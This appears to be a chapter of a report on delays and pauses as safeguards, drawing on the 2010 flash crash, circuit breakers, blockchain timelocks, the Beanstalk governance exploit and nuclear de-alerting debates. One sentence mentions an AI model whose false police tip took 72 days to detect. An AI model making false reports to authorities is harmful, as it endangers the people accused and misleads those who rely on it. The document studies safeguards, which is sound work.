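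On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the CFTC (for futures) and the SEC (for shares), explained this "flash crash" in a joint report dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used human traders and programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

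Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts and then sold them to limit their own risk. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes after 2:41. Then, in about 15 seconds, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%.

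At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to CFTC testimony on the crash, the software checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level. Each sale triggered this way can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the software detects a chain that would move the price too far, it pauses trading but keeps accepting new orders.

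Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices stabilised and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for people to study a market and decide what to do, yet selling pressure eased and buyers came back. The original program, which was the largest seller, had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising. The pause seems to have broken the feedback between the programs without stopping those sales.

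A single event can't prove this, because the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. The recovery was also incomplete. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Although a loop between programs can end in seconds, people need longer to find out whether bad news is true.

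### The shares that the pause did not cover

The pause applied only to E-Minis. Individual shares traded on other exchanges, and some of them kept falling after E-Minis began to recover.

Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built pauses into their own programs. At about 2:45, the sudden falls triggered these pauses, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They considered whether the prices came from faulty data, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Each pause may have been sensible for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed buyers when they were needed.

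With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but over 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from it. After the market closed, the exchanges and another regulator cancelled those trades.

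The cancellations worked like a reversible-action window, but the possibility of them may have made the crash worse. When deciding whether to resume trading, firms considered the risk that exchanges might cancel some of their trades. Suppose a firm bought a share at a very low price and sold it at a normal one. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it no longer had. Some firms may therefore have stayed out of the market when their buying would have helped.

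### More than a thousand halts in one morning

After the crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced trading halts for individual shares. They later introduced limit up-limit down, which restricts sudden price moves and can halt trading. A white paper listed in the SEC's *Research and Analysis* found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under limit up-limit down than before single-share halts existed. Calmer markets might explain part of the difference.

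On 24 August 2015, as fears about China's economy hit US markets, there were 1,278 trading halts. More than 80% involved exchange-traded products, commonly known as exchange-traded funds (ETFs), according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. An ETF typically holds many shares but trades like a single one. Traders normally keep its price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

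InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange that morning delayed the opening of nearly half of the securities that ETFs held. Without those prices, traders could not tell what the ETFs were worth. ETF prices fell sharply, triggering halts. The late openings don't explain all of the volatility, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares, which don't open on the New York Stock Exchange, also swung wildly.

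An SEC study found that the opening procedures and trading rules had worsened the volatility, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges had differed in when and how they responded.

In 2010 the pause covered too little of the market. In 2015 the market had plenty of safeguards, but they stopped some securities while closely connected ones kept trading. Pausing only some of a group of connected AI agents could cause similar problems. If one agent takes orders for a shop and another updates its stock records, pausing only the second could lead the first to sell goods the shop no longer has.

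### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading when a share index moves too far in one day. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 pm on Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the index reached the 5% threshold at 9:42 am and the 7% threshold at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

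The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, after it had been in force for four trading days. Its spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" outweighed the positive one, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). By Thursday's close, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute.

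Analysts complained that the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a fall of only two more percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell that day had a strong reason to do it at once.

### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam. A trader who has to sell many shares would normally spread the sale over time. If a halt seems near, the trader may sell immediately at a worse price, for fear of not being able to sell later. This extra selling brings the halt closer. Similarly, a race to put nuclear weapons back on alert could make a crisis worse by rewarding whichever side hurries.

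Jian and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing Chinese index futures before and during the four days the circuit breaker was in force. In the ten trading days before, they detected 13 sudden price jumps in 2,700 one-minute periods (0.48%). During the four days, they detected 10 in 624 (1.60%), and the jumps were more than twice as large on average. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the threshold, which did not happen in a comparison period without the rule. However, neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility rose near the threshold.

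Ten jumps is a small sample, and conditions in January may have differed in other ways. Jian and colleagues also excluded all trading after the first halt each day. This keeps the effects of the two thresholds separate, but it leaves out the minutes when the market fell from the first threshold to the second, which look most like a rush.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing found signs of the effect in the United States. In their model, investors dislike holding shares that they can't sell during a halt, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. Their data on E-Minis from 2013 to 2020 fit the model, with volatility, trading and the likelihood of sharp falls all increasing as the market approached a threshold. But bad news can both move a market towards a threshold and increase volatility, so this pattern alone doesn't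 prove that traders feared the halt.

Other studies found the opposite. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover, whether or not the exchange disclosed its thresholds. Traders can't deliberately rush to trade before a threshold is reached if they don't know where it is, so any rush should have appeared mainly where the threshold was public.

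*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the exchanges' trade body, looked at four US trading halts in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards, though exchanges have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose when the market reopened after the same halts, but that people also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

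The difference probably depends on what a trader loses by waiting, since a halt for the rest of the day gives traders far more reason to rush than a short interruption, which gives them little. The US rule leaves more room between thresholds than China's did. It stops trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after 13%, and for the rest of the day only after 20%.

South Korea may soon provide better evidence. On 29 July 2026, it had its eighth market-wide halt of the year, which lasted 20 minutes, after its main index fell more than 8% (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Another followed on 15 October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). Frequent halts could mean that the rule encourages selling, or that 2026 has been a turbulent year for Korean shares.

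The magnet effect can occur only when a delay is not yet in force but may soon be. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions always applies, so customers gain nothing by hurrying. A company that freezes its agents' payments only when it suspects fraud is more exposed to the effect, because staff who expect a freeze may rush their payments through, leaving less time to check them.

### Halts for AI trading agents

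*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests several safeguards in simulated markets where AI agents trade. One stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. With this limit, 400 agents no longer amplified either of two price shocks. The paper recommends that such limits halt trading rather than force sales, because many agents selling at once would deepen the fall.

A sensitive halt also stops harmless trading. An automatic halt with a threshold of three standard deviations stopped trading among 400 DeepSeek-based agents 0.6 times in an average calm hour. At five standard deviations, the rate fell to 0.2. Gemini-based agents moved prices more, and the same halt stopped them 2.4 times an hour at the lower threshold and 1.5 times at the higher one.

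Another safeguard makes agents find a second source before they act on a news story. When this check worked for all 400 agents, a fake headline did not lead them to trade. But when it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs.

This simulation exposes a weakness in the earlier formula, in which 75% coverage can prevent up to 75% of the harm. The 200 unprotected agents were apparently enough to cause a crash by themselves, so protecting the other 600 made little difference. When many agents can contribute to the same failure, a delay may not help much unless it covers nearly all of them.

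### How a timelock works

A timelock is code that prevents an approved change to a blockchain protocol from taking effect until a set time has passed. Users can see the pending change and, if they dislike it, withdraw their money before it takes effect. The delay is hard to skip because the protocol's own code enforces it.

Compound is a protocol for lending and borrowing digital money. People who hold its token, COMP, vote on changes. OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective* describes the schedule:

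1. Someone publishes a proposal, and nobody can vote on it for two days.
2. Voting lasts three days.
3. If the proposal passes, the timelock holds it for two more days.
4. The change can then take effect.

The blockchain timelock process is staged commitment with mandated latency, and it takes about seven days in all. The delay also creates a problem for security repairs, because while a repair waits, anyone can read it, work out what flaw it fixes, and exploit that flaw.

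### A repair that had to wait

In September 2021, Compound's voters approved Proposal 62, which changed how the protocol distributed COMP rewards to users. It passed with 729,781 votes in favour and none against, and took effect on 29 September, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). The new code let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. NewsBTC's *Compound Finance suffers bug* quotes a specialist who traced the error to two places where the code used ">" instead of ">=".

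The week-long delay before the update therefore did not prevent the error. Anyone could have examined the code during that time, but nobody stopped the update. A delay protects against mistakes only if someone uses it to find them, and a unanimous vote is weak evidence that anyone has checked the code.

People noticed the error within hours of the update. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported it that evening and said customers' deposits were safe. But a repair had to go through the same process as any other change to the protocol, so it would take at least seven days, as Blockworks explains.

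While the repair waited, someone used a function called drip() to move another $68.8 million of COMP into the exposed pool, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*. This nearly doubled the amount exposed, from about $80 million to about $149 million. The repair, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

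By 14 October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 had never left the pool, and about 200,000 were still missing. If these 493,000 tokens were worth the $149 million in the press reports, the missing ones were worth roughly $60 million. Nobody could reverse the claims, so Compound's founder publicly asked people to return the tokens and offered to let them keep 10%.

The wait may also have prevented a second mistake. Within hours of the discovery, someone submitted Proposal 63, which would have temporarily switched off COMP rewards. It won the vote, but its proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64 avoided this problem. Repairs written in a hurry can contain errors too, so letting every repair skip review would be risky.

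To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a protocol receives ten faulty updates, each costing $1 million a day until someone repairs it. Writing a repair takes one day, and a seven-day delay lets reviewers catch six of the ten faults before they do harm.

| Rule | Faulty updates that take effect | Days until repair | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 1 | $10 million |
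| Seven-day delay on updates and repairs | 4 | 8 | $32 million |
| Seven-day delay on updates only | 4 | 1 | $4 million |

The delay prevents most of the faults in this example but more than triples the total loss when it also applies to repairs. The third rule works best, though it requires a way to tell a genuine repair from a harmful change.

### A theft that anyone could have seen coming

Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a digital currency called Bean, had a faster route for emergencies. A proposal could take effect after one day if two-thirds of the votes supported it. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this route to steal its users' money. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* and Halborn's *Explained* describe the steps:

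1. The attacker deposited enough Beans to make a proposal, which would transfer the protocol's assets.
2. The proposal waited for the required 24 hours, visible to anyone.
3. The attacker took out a flash loan, a loan that the borrower takes and repays within a single transaction, and used it to gain 79% of the votes.
4. The attacker called the function emergencyCommit, which put the proposal into effect at once.
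5. The protocol's assets moved out, and the attacker repaid the loan.

Estimates of the loss depend on what they include. CertiK puts the total at about $182 million and Halborn at $181 million, and both put the attacker's profit at $76 million. In *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the protocol's development team, Beanstalk Farms, reports about $77 million in stolen user assets, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens.

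The team learned of the attack immediately and shut down voting and the protocol. It could presumably have done the same during the previous 24 hours if it had recognised the proposal as an attack. In terms of the earlier formula, coverage was complete and an attempt to stop the attack would probably have worked, but the delay prevented nothing because nobody noticed in time. An automatic alert for any proposal that moves users' money might have been enough.

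The wait also came too early. For 24 hours, the proposal had nowhere near enough support, so even someone who read it might have dismissed it as hopeless. The attacker then gained the votes and used them in one transaction, which left no time between approval and execution. Compound's timelock would have held the approved proposal for two more days, and a sudden 79% vote to move the protocol's assets would have been much harder to overlook.

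Compound's repairs were too slow, but Beanstalk's emergency route shows the danger of letting new code take effect quickly. A safer exception would let a few trusted people pause the protocol at once, while any new code still has to wait. A pause can also do damage, as Proposal 63 would have, but people can lift it. A company could apply the same rule to a coding agent by letting staff restore the last working version immediately while the agent's next update waits out the full delay.

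## Nuclear de-alerting: the case for more time before launch

Compound's timelock holds every approved change for two days, even an urgent repair. The United States and Russia, by contrast, designed many of their nuclear missiles to launch within minutes of an order. De-alerting would extend that time to hours, days or weeks. Its supporters argue that this would give people time to discover that a warning was false, and that neither country needs to launch so quickly.

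### Why missiles can launch within minutes

A land-based missile sits in an underground silo, fuelled, armed and ready to launch. Its crew works in a bunker several miles away and launches it by sending a short series of computer signals. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) reports that the United States could launch nearly all of its 450 silo-based missiles within five minutes of the president's order, and those on four or five submarines within 15 minutes. It estimates that the United States had about 920 warheads on alert and Russia about 890.

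Each country made its missiles quick to launch because it feared a surprise attack. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between them, and silos cannot be moved. But satellites and radars can detect an attack soon after it starts, so the country under attack could fire its own missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Launching nuclear missiles on signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead lands, is known as launch on warning. The US government calls it "launch under attack" and says it would first confirm the warning with several independent sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* argues that nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until the first warhead explodes.

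Bombers can take off on a warning, wait for a separate order to attack, and turn back if the warning proves false. But nobody can recall or redirect a missile after launch, and it has no self-destruct mechanism, so all the checking has to happen beforehand.

Kristensen and McKinzie quote a timeline from a group that included General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces:

| Step | Time allowed |
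|---|---|
| Warning officers judge whether the attack is real | 3 minutes |
| Commanders brief the president on the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | At most 12 minutes |
| Crews launch the missiles | 2 minutes from silos, 12 from submarines |

Missile flight times range from 12 to 30 minutes, according to Blair in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. The warning system may need up to three minutes to detect a launch. If a missile were 12 minutes away, detection, assessment, the briefing and a launch from silos would take eight and a half minutes, leaving the president three and a half to decide.

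William Odom, a military aide in the White House, once received a call about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon. It was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### Why vulnerable forces encourage an early launch

Launch on warning has never been official US policy. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) concludes that the United States and Russia have both kept it as an option without committing to it. Both have also spent heavily on weapons that should survive an attack, such as submarines and mobile missiles.

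Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that incentives matter more than official policy. If a president waits for the first explosions, the attack may destroy most of the missiles in silos, along with the command posts and communication links needed to organise a response. US war plans called for strikes on a long list of targets, and the surviving forces might not be able to carry them out. Planners could meet the plans' demands only by launching before the warheads landed.

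The preparations may push a president towards launching, though Blair did not claim that they force the decision, which still belongs to political leaders. General Lee Butler, who commanded US bombers and land-based missiles in the early 1990s, said that the system drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

The pressure to launch quickly is probably greater in Russia, which keeps most of its alert warheads on land-based missiles. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009) reports that Russia's mobile missiles spent most of their time in fixed shelters, where an attacker could find them, and that its submarines were mostly in port. Russia's radars would give only 15 minutes' warning.

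### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The data came from a software test simulation that somehow reached the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). This corrects the usual explanation, given by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

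The system automatically passed the warning to other command centres. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the warning against data directly from the satellites and radars. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none.

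*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter about the response. Officers noticed contradictions within 60 seconds and ruled the warning false in less than six minutes. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says bombers prepared for take-off. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

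The officers caught this error because they had enough time to check independent sensors. But their assessment took up to six minutes, compared with three in Cartwright's timeline. In two US false alarms, staff at warning centres reportedly lost their posts because they took eight minutes to make sense of confusing data. Such penalties give their successors a reason to decide quickly, even when the data are unclear.

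### The satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five US missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had set off a false alarm. The two countries were on bad terms, and earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, had only minutes to judge the report. The satellite seemed to be working properly, so the procedures called for him to report an attack. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm, partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with just five missiles.

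Petrov's judgement stopped the error, but he had to guess. Extra time would have mattered more here than in 1979, because a longer wait would have shown that no missiles were coming. However, Petrov could not launch anything himself, and if he had wrongly reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. The Soviet ability to launch on warning was also new. Ford writes that the Soviet Union first demonstrated it with a single missile in 1982 and had practised launching large forces this way by 1988.

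### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying scientific instruments, but its upper stages flew at about the speed and height of a Trident, a US submarine missile, and a computer identified it as one. Its path also looked suitable for blinding Russia's radars before a larger strike. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russia put its nuclear forces on full alert in response.

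Satellites showed no other launches, and Russia's leaders declared the warning a false alarm. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, which made an attack seem unlikely. As in 1979, checking a second kind of sensor resolved the question in the time available.

Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not prevent the alert. More time might have helped someone find the notice and connect it with the radar signal. It would have been better still if the radar operators had received the notice before the launch.

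### The argument for de-alerting

Blair, the political scientist Scott Sagan and others make a case that comes down to four claims:

1. False alarms will keep happening.
2. Tightly linked warning and launch systems pass errors on quickly.
3. More time lets people correct the errors.
4. A country can deter an attack without being able to launch quickly.

If all four are true, a delay before launch lowers the risk of nuclear war by mistake and sacrifices little protection.

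The evidence that false alarms recur is strong. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the US warning system for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. In the 18 months to June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to sensors. They held another 147, nearly two a week, about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. Four incidents reached the next level, which brings in more senior officers. These had different causes: the 1979 simulation, real Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise, a falling piece of a rocket that looked like a missile on radar, and a faulty computer chip. None reached the final level, which includes the president.

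These numbers also show that people filtered out nearly all the alarms early. Hart and Goldwater expected more false alerts but denied that those of June 1980 had brought the country close to nuclear war. The same incident can be evidence that the safeguards work or that everyone was lucky, a problem Sagan calls "the catch 22 of close calls".

The lack of a mistaken launch so far can't settle whether the risk is acceptably low. Suppose the chance of one had been 1% a year since 1962, when the United States first put land-based missiles on alert. Most people would find that rate unacceptable, yet the chance of getting through 64 years without a mistaken launch would still be 0.99 to the power of 64, or about 53%.

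Sagan's claim about tightly linked systems draws on the work of Charles Perrow, who argued that some organisations will have serious accidents however hard they try to prevent them. In these organisations, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and each step follows the last so quickly that people have no time to improvise.

To check its lines to other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them a test message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, although the sensors showed no attack. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the false numbers. Three days later, while they were trying to find the fault, it happened again and the crews started their engines a second time.

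Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the message. The bomber command also told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. These changes dealt with the fault without adding a fixed delay. Sagan argues that each such safeguard also makes a system more complex, which can hide some errors and create others. But the direct sensor data helped expose the errors of 1979 and 1980, so linking more parts together does not always make a system more dangerous.

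The claim that time allows correction is especially convincing for false missile warnings, because if nothing has exploded by the time the missiles should have landed, there was no attack. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip, so no practical hold would have caught it. By contrast, all three false alarms were detected in less than an hour, so a one-hour delay would have been long enough to catch them. In the earlier formula, F(T) would be close to 1 for this kind of error.

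Cartwright's group nevertheless proposed a delay of 24 to 72 hours. A longer delay has other uses, such as giving the authorities time to stop a launch the president never ordered. Cartwright and the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin warn that hackers could also cause false alarms, and these might last longer than those caused by a computer fault if the hackers kept feeding in false data.

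The claim about deterrence is the most disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that an attacker has to fear a devastating response, even if it isn't immediate. US submarines could retaliate hours or days after an attack because Russia cannot find them at sea. Kristensen and McKinzie calculated that if both countries took all their missiles off alert and one then attacked by surprise, about 88 US warheads or 37 Russian ones would survive in their silos. Using a US military computer model, they estimated that 37 warheads aimed at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties.

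This seems to conflict with Blair's point about command posts. If an attack destroys the means of ordering retaliation, the surviving missiles are useless, so speed matters. Both points can hold if a country needs far less to deter an attack than to carry out its full war plan. A damaged command system might fail to coordinate strikes on hundreds of targets but still get an order to one submarine. The US government has said its submarines and their command system would survive a surprise attack. Blair still wanted stronger command systems as part of de-alerting, which suggests he did not assume this.

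The claim is weaker for Russia, because more of its weapons are vulnerable. Blair therefore suggested that the United States could de-alert first, as long as enough of its forces could survive an attack. Russia would then have less reason to fear an attack and might follow. Opponents reply that de-alerting could set off a re-alerting race, in which both sides rush to restore readiness in a crisis.

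### Methods that add hours, days or months

Blair sets out four methods and estimates how long each would take to reverse:

| Method | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Remove quick-launch options from war plans and targets from missiles | Many hours for the targets, many days for the procedures |
| Disable the launch circuits | About 24 hours for most of the force |
| Store warheads apart from their missiles but nearby | Days to weeks |
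| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months |

Procedural changes are easy to adopt, but nothing physical enforces them. In a crisis, a president might order everyone to ignore the new procedures, and the only remaining delay before launch would be the time needed to reload the targets.

If a missile's launch circuit is disabled, someone has to visit the silo to restore it before the missile can be launched. Every US missile silo has a safety switch that breaks the circuit that would ignite the missile's first stage. Maintenance workers use it to protect themselves, and the launch crew can still monitor the missile while the circuit is broken. The silos are at least three miles apart, and Blair estimated that crews would need about half a day to reach all 450. The first missile could be ready much sooner, so this would delay a large attack more than a single launch. For submarines,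 Blair proposed leaving out certain electronic devices that the missile tubes need for a launch.

Storing warheads apart from their missiles takes longer to undo. In Blair's plan, the United States would keep 225 unarmed missiles in silos and their warheads in 225 otherwise empty silos next to them. Submarines would carry warheads and missiles in separate tubes. The warheads would not all be stored in one place, so that an attacker would still face many scattered targets.

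Central depots would add the most time, but they would be the most dangerous option if one side cheated, because a few hidden weapons could destroy a rival's entire stock. Blair would therefore use depots only with strict inspection, protection against a small nuclear attack, and the participation of other nuclear powers.

The EastWest Institute lists cruder methods, such as covering silos with several metres of earth or removing the missiles' guidance units. An earth cover would delay a launch until someone cleared it away, and would be much easier to see from outside than the position of a switch.

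### What governments have already done

Governments have used several of these methods. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert. Until then, some were loaded and ready to take off within 15 minutes. Crews stored the weapons separately, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that getting the aircraft ready would take up to 24 hours. Bush also ordered 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, and crews disabled them with the safety switch within two days. The Soviet Union responded by announcing that its bombers would stay off alert, with their weapons in storage.

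In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to keep their missiles aimed at the open ocean during routine operations. This added almost no time before a launch, because the missiles stayed armed and fuelled and crews could reload the real targets within minutes. Ocean targeting would make an accidental launch less harmful, since the missile should land in the sea. But it offers no protection if leaders believe a false alarm, because they would order crews to use the real targets. US Strategic Command accepted the change because it would have "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

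NATO made a much larger change to its aircraft that can carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. In 1995 it lengthened their preparation time for a nuclear mission from minutes to weeks, and in 2002 to months. Many of the bombs stayed in vaults beneath the aircraft, so most of the delay presumably comes from preparing the aircraft and crews. Britain announced in 1998 that its submarine on patrol, which still carried armed missiles, would need days of notice to fire instead of a few minutes.

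Kristensen and McKinzie say that none of these steps proved destabilising, despite earlier warnings. Ford considers the 1991 steps a weak precedent because they mostly affected weapons that the two countries no longer thought they needed, and both kept other missiles on alert. Ford's first point is fair for the Minuteman II, which was due to be scrapped, but less so for the bombers, many of which stayed in service. However, the missiles still on alert made it easier to stand the bombers down.

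Britain is a better precedent because it came to rely entirely on submarines for nuclear deterrence. It accepted a delay of days for its whole nuclear force, at least in its procedures. But it kept a submarine at sea at all times, where an attacker would struggle to find it. Russia could not easily have copied this, since its submarines made no patrols in 2002.

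## Nuclear de-alerting: the objections from deterrence

When Britain lengthened its submarines' notice to fire in 1998, it rejected the further delays of keeping the submarines in port or storing their warheads ashore. Kristensen and McKinzie report that the government feared worsening a crisis by sending a submarine to sea during it, and feared having to make decisions sooner and in more of a hurry. A delay can therefore reduce the time leaders have to decide as well as increase it, and opponents of de-alerting base their case on this.

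### How a re-alerting race would unfold

The main objection is that two rivals who had both slowed down their missiles would rush to restore them in a crisis. With invented times, the race might go like this:

1. Countries A and B have both taken their missiles off alert. Each needs 24 hours to restore them.
2. A crisis begins. Each government fears that the other will restore its missiles first.
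3. A starts work, perhaps only as a precaution. B notices six hours later and starts too.
4. A finishes after 24 hours. B needs another six, and during that time A could destroy missiles that B cannot yet launch.
5. B can see this coming. Before A finishes, B may attack with whatever missiles it has ready, or bomb A's warhead depots with ordinary weapons.
6. A can see that coming too, so it has a reason to strike as soon as it has enough missiles ready.

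This can happen even if neither government wants a war. Ford compares it to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on winning victories before Russia's slower army had finished mobilising. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany lost part of its advantage with every day it waited.

A's advantage lasts for the length of B's late start plus any extra time B needs to get ready. If B takes 10% longer than A, that extra time is about two and a half hours when A needs 24 hours, but nine days when A needs 90 days. Longer delays give diplomats more time, but they can also lengthen the period in which only one side is ready.

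Equal re-alerting speeds would be hard to arrange. The United States depends more on submarines than Russia does, so a rule that sent submarines back to port to collect their warheads would slow the United States more. Ford cites a Russian view that ensuring equal times while checking compliance is "an almost insoluble task". Each side would also want to practise restoring its missiles faster, and might secretly keep a few ready. In Ford's worst case, both sides secretly keep missiles ready and each believes the other has not. One then attacks, expecting no immediate reply, and the other launches the missiles it kept ready.

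### Why slow forces might invite an attack

In *Statement On Nuclear Deterrence*, Kathleen Bailey (1998) told a US Senate subcommittee that de-alerting would make a first strike more attractive. She worked at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, but was giving a personal view. Deterrence works if a possible attacker believes that its victim can and will retaliate. If missiles in known silos can't launch quickly, an enemy that has kept some of its own missiles ready has more to gain by striking first.

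In a crisis, a president would then have to choose between restoring the missiles to alert, which might provoke an attack, and leaving them exposed. Bailey thought the United States might hesitate, which would itself weaken deterrence.

Storing warheads separately would also give an enemy more places to put a weapon out of action. Ford cites Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, on these extra "disabling points". An attacker could target a depot or a submarine in port, for example, and might not need nuclear weapons to do it.

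Bailey also listed practical problems. Warheads are easier to steal when they are not on their missiles. Crews would have to practise restoring the weapons, which is expensive, or risk mistakes when doing it in a hurry. Missiles might also fail when crews switched them back on, as light bulbs tend to.

There is some evidence that skills decline in de-alerted forces. In 2007, US Air Force personnel mistakenly loaded nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them across the country. US bombers had been off alert since 1991, and Ford reports that investigators found "a diminished focus on the nuclear mission" going back to the end of the Cold War. But the cause was neglect, which better training could have corrected, and de-alerted forces don't have to be neglected.

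Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, argued to the Senate in 2012 that a land-based missile "gives the President the most time to consider options because it is prompt".

The arithmetic partly supports this. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, calculate that if US missiles must launch before enemy missiles arrive, silo-based missiles allow up to 28 minutes to check the warning and decide, while submarine-based missiles, which take longer to launch, allow only 18. A quicker launch therefore allows a later decision. But a president willing to wait for the first explosions doesn't face this deadline, so a quick launch gains little. General Cartwright concluded that keeping missiles ready severely limits a president's time to think.

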